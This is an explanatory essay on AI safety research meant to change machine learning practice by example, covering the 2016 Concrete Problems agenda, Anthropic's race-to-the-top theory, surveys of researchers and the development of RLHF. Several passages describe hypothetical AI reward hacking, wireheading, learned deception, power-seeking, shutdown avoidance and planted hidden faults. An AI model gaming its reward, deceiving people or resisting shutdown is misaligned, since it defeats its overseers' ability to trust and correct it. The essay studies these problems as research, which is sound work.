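# AI safety research meant to change machine learning practice by example

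## What demonstration research is and how it is supposed to change practice

In 2016 researchers from Google and several other institutions published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open questions about how to keep AI systems from behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Years later, the AI company Anthropic released a conversation among its co-founders in which one of the paper's authors called it "almost a kind of political project," because many colleagues did not take the subject seriously and the authors hoped that a list of reasonable problems would change that.

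Demonstration research is research meant both to find something out and to persuade other researchers to change what they do. It falls short of the second aim if colleagues accept the finding but carry on as before. In AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, such work has included lists of problems, new ways of training models, researchers' organised attempts to make their own systems misbehave, published tests for dangerous abilities, and experiments in which researchers deliberately make a model go wrong and observe how it does so.

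### The field it set out to change

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote out. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model performs well on the examples. Language models learn this way to predict the next word of a text, and large ones can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. People in the field call the organisations that build such models laboratories, though the biggest are companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

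Academics in machine learning publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review submissions, and accepted papers help people get jobs. Reviewers' views of what counts as a proper subject therefore strongly influence what students choose to study. Money also influences what gets studied. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observed that much frontier research had moved from universities to industry because it depended so heavily on scale. Anyone who wanted to change practice thus had to reach both the academics who judge papers and the handful of companies that build the largest systems.

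Anthropic's founders remember neither audience as welcoming around 2014 to 2016. One recalled that in 2014 there were things a researcher could not say. Another blamed the "AI winter", a period when earlier promises had failed and confidence in the field collapsed, for leaving researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. Warning about powerful AI meant claiming that AI could become powerful, which sounded boastful. A third founder described two kinds of scientific caution, one that takes possible harms seriously and one that treats belief in a technology's success as arrogance, and thought the second had been dominant in the field. Much of the existing safety literature was also abstract, which did not help. A founder with an engineering background remembered asking advisers in 2016 how to contribute and hearing either that the work required great skill in decision theory, the mathematical study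 of choice, or that no such AI was coming.

These recollections come from people who describe themselves as having been right before everyone else, which is a reason to trust them somewhat less. They do explain why people making the early case for safety tried to make it look like ordinary machine learning.

### Experiments and demonstrations

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished demonstrations from experiments in a 1988 paper on public experiments. The organisers of a demonstration largely know what will happen and stage it for an audience that does not, whereas the result of an experiment is in doubt and specialists argue about what it means.

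His clearest case comes from British nuclear power. The Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy containers called flasks, which made the public uneasy. In July 1984, the board drove a diesel train into a flask at a hundred miles an hour while millions watched on television (Collins and Pinch 2002, *Crash!*). The crash wrecked the train, and the flask lost 0.26 pounds of its 100 pounds of internal pressure, according to Discover Magazine, which put the cost of the whole series of stunts at about £4 million. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, told the cameras that anyone still unconvinced would not "be convinced by anything". According to IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, Millions of People Tuned In*, engineers learned little from the crash that they could not have learned from conventional tests.

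In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Collins wrote of a training exercise in his own discipline that when everyone knows in advance that a thing can be done, doing it is "merely a display of competence" rather than a discovery. Such displays are how surgeons and pilots earn trust, but they support a narrower conclusion than audiences tend to draw, because the organiser picks the conditions. The crash showed that one flask survived one collision, which is weaker than Marshall's claim that the flasks were safe.

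In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins said that scientific work looks more decisive the further people are from it, which is why outsiders can be surer than insiders. Seeing a flask intact can be enough to convince a television audience. AI safety researchers who demonstrate a result to other machine learning researchers have a harder audience to convince, because it knows how much a model's behaviour depends on the set-up.

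Most of the AI work falls between Collins's two poles. A team that tries a new training method does not know how well the method will work, but it may choose a task where success would be easy to see. Each project has to be examined separately to determine how uncertain its outcome was and who its intended audience was.

### How an example becomes a norm

For a piece of research to change practice by example, four things have to happen. People must notice it, believe it and copy it, and the copying must outlast the first enthusiasm. If each step had an even chance once the one before it had succeeded, about one project in sixteen would get all the way. (The figure is only an illustration; nobody has measured these odds.)

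Getting noticed is hard. Collins describes the letters that scientists receive from strangers who believe they have overturned relativity. One or two might be right, but nobody has time to check each one, so scientists judge them by their source. Warnings about AI from outside machine learning risked being dismissed in the same way, so it makes sense to recruit authors with good reputations and affiliations. Citations, invited talks and conference workshops are evidence that the work has been noticed, and the strongest evidence comes from people with no earlier tie to the authors. The typical failure is to get attention only from journalists or people who already agreed.

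Signs that a demonstration has changed beliefs include independent groups getting the same result, critics conceding a point, and surveys differing before and after. However, a determined critic can hold out for a long time. *The Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1975) describes how a scientist whose finding others fail to reproduce can reply that the others did the experiment badly. The only direct measure of whether they did it well is whether they got the right answer, which is what is in dispute. A sceptic can use the same argument against a staged result by saying that the staging produced it.

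Evidence can also be too unclear to convince anyone. In a review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were released before longer laboratory trials ended. Anthropic had hoped to use such results to persuade other companies and governments, but it admitted that its uncertainty made for a weak case.

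Copying, or adoption, means that another group takes up a method, dataset, test or term, for whatever reason. It is easier to trace than belief because papers and product documents record it. Adoption can go wrong in two ways. A group may take the name of a practice but leave out the demanding part, or a practice may spread because it is useful, without anyone accepting the argument for it. The standard example of the second problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged an ongoing debate among safety researchers over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, given how much economic value it generates, and answered that it was.

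A practice that lasts becomes a norm, meaning that members of the field expect it of one another and notice when it is missing. The best signs of a norm are that newcomers follow the practice without knowing who started it, it survives the departure of its champions, and somebody complains when a competitor skips it. Fashions fail this test, and so do practices whose pioneer retreats. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened some of its commitments and added regular public risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expresses hope that other companies will copy the reports, and concern that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

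### Evidence that persuasion was the aim

Whether a project counts as demonstration research depends on its authors' aims, and the evidence of those aims comes in three grades.

The strongest evidence that work was meant as a demonstration is a statement of that aim in the paper itself or in another document of the time. The electricity board's information and public affairs department made a film of the train crash and called it *Operation Smash Hit*, which leaves little doubt that the crash was meant as a demonstration. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in March 2022 that Anthropic should set a good example, encourage others to do the same, and work with them towards "positive norms for the field". His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, added that it published its safety research partly so that other organisations could use and adapt it. They said this before the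 company had released a product or a safety policy, so later success cannot have influenced their account.

Statements made years afterwards are weaker evidence of a work's purpose. One example is the "political project" remark, whose speaker conceded that the paper's choice of problems had not held up well but thought it important as an exercise in building consensus. Both claims may be true, but a purpose announced late can make a work seem successful when it would otherwise be judged a failure, and people tend to remember their motives as tidier than they were. Sometimes a later account points to something a reader can check. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was written by someone who worked in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. It lists their original goals, warns that the list reflects only the author's own thinking, and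 refers readers to METR's first blog post on the subject.

Other people's inferences are the weakest evidence that a paper was meant to persuade. An observer sees a vivid scenario, a press release and a memorable name and concludes that the researchers wanted to persuade, but they may only have been trying to write clearly. Inferences also depend on the observer's sympathies, since an admirer will see public spirit in the same facts that a critic sees as marketing.

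### Why adoption does not settle the matter

A project may have changed nothing even if it was clearly meant to change practice and others are known to have copied it. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between how far a practice has spread and how far it would have spread without the project, and nobody can observe the second quantity. The effect is often best expressed as a length of time. If others would have arrived at the same method two years later, the project made it available two years earlier.

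Adoption is easily mistaken for influence, as Anthropic's 2026 review shows. The company counted among its successes that its policy "did encourage" others to adopt similar standards, citing the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published within months. The timing is consistent with that claim, but also with other explanations. According to Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022 and decided that it should come from a third party, because rivals would be less willing to copy a single company. Christiano then worked out the concept separately, and Anthropic announced its version within a month or two of his. If METR was pitching the same idea around the industry, the rivals may have been responding to METR. Governments were also applying pressure. One founder recalled a 2023 White House meeting at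 which senior officials let the company know that they were watching. It is also a separate question how closely the competitors followed Anthropic's policy.

Staff moving between companies also makes influence harder to trace. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and Google before 2021, on subjects including language models and learning from human preferences. When OpenAI or Google later uses a method that Anthropic also uses, it may be continuing its own earlier work.

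Some kinds of evidence for an example's influence are stronger than the fact that a change in practice followed it. An adopter may name the example that led it to change, which is the strongest evidence when the adopter gains nothing by crediting a competitor. Copies may reproduce arbitrary details that nobody would think of independently. A similar group that never saw the example may carry on as before, which gives at least a rough estimate of *Y*₀, the outcome without the example.

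### Anthropic's theory and its commercial side

*Core views*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, is the fullest statement of how a company might change AI by example. Seven people had left OpenAI two years earlier to found Anthropic. In *Core views*, the company gave its motto as "show, don't tell" and said it had focused on steadily releasing safety research valuable to the wider AI community.

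In this account, what Anthropic can demonstrate depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, good tests will demonstrate that systems are safe. If catastrophe is possible but avoidable with a large effort, the company's job is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and to spread them. If the problem is close to unsolvable, its job is to gather as much evidence as it can that safety methods fail, and to warn the world's institutions so that they can stop the development of dangerous AI. Persuasion goes from a by-product of the research in the first case to nearly its whole purpose in the last. Anthropic also argued that showing that safety work makes models more valuable "may" give competing developers a reason to invest in it.

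Anthropic argued that all this requires large models, because some methods work only on them and some dangers may appear only in them. Dario Amodei had told the Future of Life Institute that models improve smoothly at predicting the next word as they grow, but can gain other abilities abruptly. In his example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got them right 70 or 80 percent of the time. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at a large grant-maker, had also argued in 2021 for safety work on the strongest models available. Anthropic recognised the danger that safety research which needs powerful models can hasten their development. It said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and that after training the first Claude in spring 2022 it had put safety research ahead of release.

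A "race to the top" is the hoped-for process in which one company's visible safety work pushes its competitors to match it. In Anthropic's recorded conversation, the founders explain that when a company does well in the market, rivals look for the reasons and copy them, including safety if it is one of them. One founder compared this to building seat belts that everyone else can then install. Customers, regulators and job-seekers add pressure. Another founder argued against failing nobly, because if careful people refuse to compete, people who do not care will make the decisions. One member of the group had been reluctant to leave OpenAI because they were unsure that another AI laboratory would make the world better off, and had argued for a nonprofit that did only safety research.

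The theory works only if buyers can recognize safety and will pay for it. Anthropic's founders report that customers say they choose Claude because it is safer, and that these customers want models that do not make things up and that resist jailbreaks. This is the seller's own account of what its customers say. The demand it describes also covers only some kinds of safety, since a firm that wants a reliable help-desk assistant has little reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service stealing the model.

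The theory also recommends what a profit-seeking company would do anyway. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists igniting a race to the top among the company's values and adds that "the market agrees". *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, says commercial success is "central to our mission", partly because it brings more influence over industry norms. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* drew on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, who saw no contradiction between the company's cautious reputation and its sale of some of the most advanced AI in the world. By October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public, investors had a large stake in that view. Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human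 extinction*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) nonetheless thought, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

When safety helps sell products, a company that sincerely cares about it and one with only commercial motives will act the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart by their conduct. Expensive safety measures would reveal the difference, but other companies are least likely to copy those. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had been able to implement its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that the stricter ones it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible unless other companies and governments also acted.

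## Getting safety accepted as a machine learning subject

Before companies could compete over safety, machine learning researchers had to accept it as a sensible research subject. Many did not in 2016. The White House held a series of symposia on AI that summer. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, reported that researchers there were adamant that talks should cover only short-term issues, although control, transparency and bias then came up in their own research. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

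In the same interview, Dario Amodei, who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI, described the article on safety that he and five colleagues had published in June as an "agenda paper". An agenda paper lists open problems, summarises existing work on each, and suggests what to try next, but reports no new results. It persuades by offering readers something they already want. A doctoral student needs a question that a supervisor will recognise and reviewers will accept, and a list of such questions, with references and suggested experiments, saves months of searching, even if the student does not share the authors' reasons for caring. Amodei thought that many doubters had objected mainly to the vagueness of AI risk, and that they liked the paper because they could write their own papers about the problems it listed.

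### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They sorted its possible failures by where the design had gone wrong, starting with the objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing.

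Sometimes the scoring formula is wrong. One resulting problem is *negative side effects*. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room has no reason to go round a vase in its path. Another is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by cheating. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one whose score depends on how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain.

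In other cases the designers know what they want the system to do, but it is impractical to check often whether the system is doing it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. It could ask the people in the office about every object, but people wouldn't buy a robot that interrupted them so often. Getting it to behave well from only a few answers is the problem of *scalable oversight*.

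Even with the right objective, a system can do damage while it is learning, or because it was trained in a different setting from the one where it works. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, so a robot experimenting with ways of mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Preventing this is called *safe exploration*. A robot trained on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pet with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the ability to avoid such mistakes *robustness to distributional shift*, because the situations the robot meets have a different distribution from those in its training.

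*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned worries into research questions, as its treatment of side effects shows. An obvious fix is to penalise a robot for changing the room it works in, for instance by subtracting *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. But such a robot would also try to stop everybody else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but this fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous, as when the robot is holding something heavy. Another approach is to penalise "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its surroundings. But a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it has two settings. Worse, a robot penalised for having options might smash a vase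 now so that it can't smash it later. The paper's discussion of side effects ends with an experiment that a student could begin the same week: build a toy world with a block to move and vases scattered at random, and see whether an agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

That experiment deliberately requires no opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. Several of their problems nevertheless came from people who did invoke such scenarios. Writers on advanced AI had long worried about "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. *Concrete Problems* treated it as one variety of reward hacking, alongside video-game glitches and advertising software that keeps promoting whatever is already popular.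 Earlier informal discussions of "low impact agents" had covered side effects. Near its end, the paper mentions the institutes where much of this thinking had taken place under the heading "Futurist Community", and remarks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, worked at a more philosophical level.

Amodei believed that little was lost by presenting concerns about advanced AI as ordinary machine learning problems. He told Conn's listeners that the catastrophes described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom were what the paper's problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he held that the most valuable safety research was also useful for present-day problems and could proceed like any other machine learning research. If he was right, a student who stops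 a program from cheating at a video game is also helping to make more powerful systems safe, whatever the student's motives. But if advanced systems fail in ways that present ones do not, a list restricted to what researchers can already test will draw people away from the problems that matter most. Amodei answered that science progresses mostly by testing an idea, seeing which part fails and trying again, and that work on current systems would eventually help researchers understand later ones.

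### How the authors won support

The founder who called the paper "almost a kind of political project" in Anthropic's recorded conversation was almost certainly Chris Olah, who shared the lead authorship with Amodei. Transcripts of the recording do not name the speakers. However, Amodei has just said that "Chris knows the story", the next speaker tells it in the first person, and Olah is the only other co-author among the company's founders. (Anthropic's recording also exists in an automatic transcript that gives this speaker the same label as someone who answers to "Chris", but it attaches the label to another founder's lines as well.)

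Olah remembered that the authors took many of their problems from existing literature and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. He then spent a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, to build support for publishing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, affiliated with Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thanked 29 people for comments or discussions, including Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI. A nervous student could infer from these names that an interest in safety would not end a career, although an acknowledgement is not an endorsement and long lists of them are common.

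Statements from 2016 also show that the authors wanted to change how colleagues talked about safety. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post with which Google launched the paper, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called it essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. Amodei's explanation that August was more scholarly. He had found relevant work scattered across literatures that had little to do with one another, much of it older than the recent successes of neural networks, and he wanted to bring it together. (Years later he added that he had been procrastinating on some other project.)

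Olah conceded that the choice of problems had not held up well, but he did not say which ones he would drop. One likely weakness is that the authors were picturing agents that learn by trial and error and know nothing else about the world. Amodei observed in 2016 that people avoid breaking things on an errand because they have common sense, which machines lacked. Language models pick up a good deal of common sense from text, and Anthropic's founders recall that this was part of the models' appeal. The list has lasted better as an introduction to the subject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it, along with its cleaning robot example, to explain what safety problems are. Scalable oversight, one of the problems on the list, points towards the training on human feedback that several of the authors went on to develop.

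### Who was persuaded

Amodei reported in August 2016 that the response had been more positive than he expected. Newspapers wrote that Google was getting practical about AI concerns, and both newcomers to machine learning and people established in the field were telling him they wanted to work on these topics.

Much of the published praise came from people who already supported AI safety research. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper "a milestone", but the authors had thanked her for detailed feedback on it. She was writing on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund Paul Christiano's share of the work. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy said it was "very excited", and disclosed that four of the authors were its friends and technical advisors. OpenAI, which had co-written the paper, described the problems as very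 practical in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). It also reported early adoption, with some of the problems already appearing in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning.

The most telling reaction came from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had publicly argued against long-term worries about AI. According to Amodei, he told a journalist, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni had no stake in the paper, but it left out the claims he disputed, so he could welcome it without changing his mind about them.

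Amodei also said that he had met nobody who thought these problems should be left alone. His interviewer, the risk researcher Seth Baum, suspected that indifference was the greater obstacle. When Baum had talked to fellow engineers about the social effects of their work, they listened politely and then told him to get back to work. Because researchers specialise, Amodei did not mind if even a large part of the field took that attitude, as long as enough others took up the subject.

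### The second agenda

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published what they called a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. Two of the four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 list, and the affiliations were again Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They divided the subject into four areas:

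- **Robustness**: withstanding attacks and rare events.
- **Monitoring**: detecting misuse, hidden faults and abilities that nobody expected.
- **Alignment**: giving systems objectives that capture what people value.
- **Systemic safety**: using machine learning to protect the world around AI systems, for example by finding weaknesses in software or improving the forecasts that governments rely on.

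"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" used real disasters as examples instead of a cleaning robot. These included the stock market crash of 2010, in which automated traders wiped out a trillion dollars in minutes, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people and which Hendrycks and colleagues blamed on shortcuts taken to keep up with competitors. Large language models had also arrived, and they could pick up skills that nobody had set out to teach them, such as arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities. They also suggested planting hidden faults in models to test whether detection methods could find them.

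They wrote more openly about alarming possibilities than *Concrete Problems* had in 2016. They said that advanced systems might learn to deceive people simply because deception wins approval, and that researchers should look for unintended goals such as seeking power. *Concrete Problems* had mentioned the possibility that an agent might coerce or harm the people who supply its reward in only one sentence, as part of a list.

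Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that the field ought to study safety, and soon, whereas earlier authors had mostly tried to show that it could. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about three quarters of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. Solutions also need time to be tested. In the nineteenth century, a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for years before anyone found the flaw. Regulation usually follows a catastrophe, and companies in a hurry cut corners, but ready-made safety methods would make caution cheaper for companies and easier for governments to demand.

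At the end of the paper, they pointed out that people ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because they take safety for granted. Baum had used the same comparison in 2016 and credited it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The comparison describes a norm well, but they were still presenting it as an aspiration, which suggests that machine learning had not adopted such a norm in the meantime.

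It is hard to say how far the first agenda made the second possible, since progress in language models might have emboldened the second group anyway. *Concrete Problems* was also one of several safety agendas from that period. Thousands of people had signed a 2015 open letter calling for research on beneficial AI, with a list of priorities by Russell and others attached. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that a technical agenda by Jessica Taylor and others, also from 2016, covered similar topics to *Concrete Problems*. A DeepMind team that built small test environments for safety problems in 2017 cited several of these agendas together. Without Amodei and Olah, machine learning researchers would still have had lists of safety problems, but they would probably have waited longer for one written in their own vocabulary and signed by people at the field's leading laboratories.

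### Trying out the message on researchers

One can test whether vocabulary and authorship make that much difference. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who both supported AI safety work, ran a pilot study with 28 machine learning researchers chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences. As part of a longer survey, the participants went through several introductions to AI safety and rated each from one to seven for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

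Steinhardt, co-author of both agenda papers, came first with a series of blog posts on how AI systems change as they grow. Next were a recorded talk by Gates and an article by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by Schulman and Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard did badly, and Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical treatment of the danger did worst. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for the views of people who build AI. They disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear or human extinction. Gates and Burns remarked that people already committed to AI safety thought highly of Cotra's and Carlsmith's texts, so sending colleagues one's own favorites could backfire. Safety practitioners interviewed later for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reached no consensus, but reliance on overly theoretical argument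 was among the mistakes they mentioned most often.

With 28 people, the exact order means little. If ratings typically varied by a point and a half, each average would be uncertain by about half a point either way. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is more believable than the gaps between adjacent ones.

Readers of the study immediately raised a more serious objection. Steinhardt's posts made no explicit claim about human extinction and hardly mentioned alignment, so researchers may have liked them for leaving out the controversial part. By this measure, an article on an unrelated subject could have won. One reader guessed that the typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment research existed and why some people feared catastrophe. Gates and Burns had not asked participants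 whether anything had changed their minds.

The talk is evidence against the simplest form of this objection, since it dealt with alignment and extinction throughout and still scored near the top. But it was also a report to machine learning researchers on what their peers think, and the participants probably knew that the speaker was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates saw no sign of flattery in their comments. Another reader suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of Steinhardt's lead came from his standing in the field. A third reader proposed putting *Unsolved Problems* through the same test. Both experiments would help evaluate Olah's strategy of recruiting credible authors.

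The readers also disagreed about whether a gentle introduction is honest. One argued that it gets people thinking about a subject, so that months later they are more open to the stronger claims or reach them on their own. Another found this frightening, because a technique that makes arguments easier to accept works equally well for false ones. The first replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and would be happy for opponents to use the same approach. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether people who come to the subject without the stronger claims will choose useful problems, which is also the doubt about the 2016 list.

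Gates had also tried direct conversation, interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Gates asked when they expected very advanced AI, then presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have reasons to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

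Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. It is easy to read too much into the first figure, because a "lasting effect" may be small and need not be in the direction Gates hoped for. Researchers may also have been reluctant to tell Gates, after a long and friendly conversation, that it had made no difference. There was no comparison group of researchers whom Gates had not interviewed, so nobody knows how many would have reported a change of view over the same months just from following the news. Almost everyone interviewed replied to the follow-up, but researchers who agreed to spend an hour or so discussing the future of AI in the first place were probably more open to the subject than those who declined.

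Some of the other figures have a further bias, acknowledged in the analysis of the interviews. Of the 58 people asked whether they had changed their minds during the conversation, 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so. Of the 55 asked about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

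The 15% is closer to what demonstration research is meant to achieve, since it concerns what people did. But it amounts to about fifteen researchers, and personal interviews are a slow way to reach a field of many thousands. The reasons people gave in the interviews are perhaps more useful. Nearly all those interested in alignment said they would need to learn more, or have a specific research question or some incentive, before they could start. An agenda paper can supply the question. Those who were not interested often had other priorities or thought the problem belonged to somebody else. Some said they would first need to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

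## Human feedback training and the first aligned assistants

Researchers may agree that a problem is real and still ignore a solution that looks too expensive. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many people working on alignment, thought it was impractical to train AI systems on costly human judgements. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015 and expected it to run into deeper difficulties later, for instance when systems did work that people could no longer judge. But he could hardly interest anyone in those difficulties while they believed the method would fail for mundane reasons.

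Christiano set out to build a method for training AI systems with human feedback. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing it with a computer program in place of human judges, which would have shown how much feedback the method needed. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Christiano told this story years later and has a stake in the method's reputation, but it is an unusually specific account of researchers designing an experiment with an audience in mind.

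### How the method works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks that people can judge but cannot reduce to a formula. For example, most readers can say which of two summaries is better, though nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary good. RLHF turns thousands of these choices into a score that a computer can calculate for any summary, then trains a model to write summaries that score well.

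Human feedback training begins with a person picking the better of two answers the model produced to the same request. Researchers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people are more consistent when they compare.

Researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which OpenAI's papers call a reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. The numbers predict people's choices by this formula:

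*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Suppose the preference model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person will prefer A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the preference model's parameters to minimize the average penalty over all the comparisons. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

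In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No person has to read these answers, which is why the method is affordable. It is also how the method can go wrong. The preference model is only a rough copy of people's judgement, and a language model that optimises hard against it will find answers that score well and that people would dislike. This is the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems* had described. OpenAI's researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they had started with:

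*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to request *x*, *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and *β* is 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points.

### From backflips to a product

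In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, tried the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the one they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers hid the tasks' existing scoring formulas from the learning system and used them afterwards to check how well it had done. With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Its results on Atari games were uneven even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert it never got past the first level.

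The easiest result to show other people was a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. It was unclear how to write a scoring formula for a backflip, but the robot learned to do one repeatedly, landing upright, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour.

The researchers answered the objection about cost by pointing out that people had given feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. In a footnote, they put the cost of a typical Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Since labour now cost about as much as computing, even a much more efficient use of people's time would save little. They cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and said they followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was the first evidence that this approach could work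 economically with modern systems.

They also found that anyone copying their method would need people to keep judging the system's behavior as it changed. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

Companies building language models weren't interested in video games, so OpenAI next had to show that the method worked on text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier OpenAI project had run into trouble because its hired judges and its researchers disagreed about what a good summary was. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered the judges' questions in a shared chat room. The judges agreed with the researchers 77%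 of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the Reddit users themselves 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the longer summaries that the feedback-trained models wrote, but a larger one still won about 65% of comparisons after the researchers corrected for length. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons for others to use. In their abstract, they hoped the evidence would lead others in the field to "pay closer attention" to whether their training objectives produce the behaviour they want. This is better evidence of a persuasive aim than Christiano's later recollection because it was written at the time of the work.

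*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., March 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on the kinds of request OpenAI's customers made. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for the system to imitate and then rank the system's own answers, four to nine at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons and takes less time than judging each pair separately.

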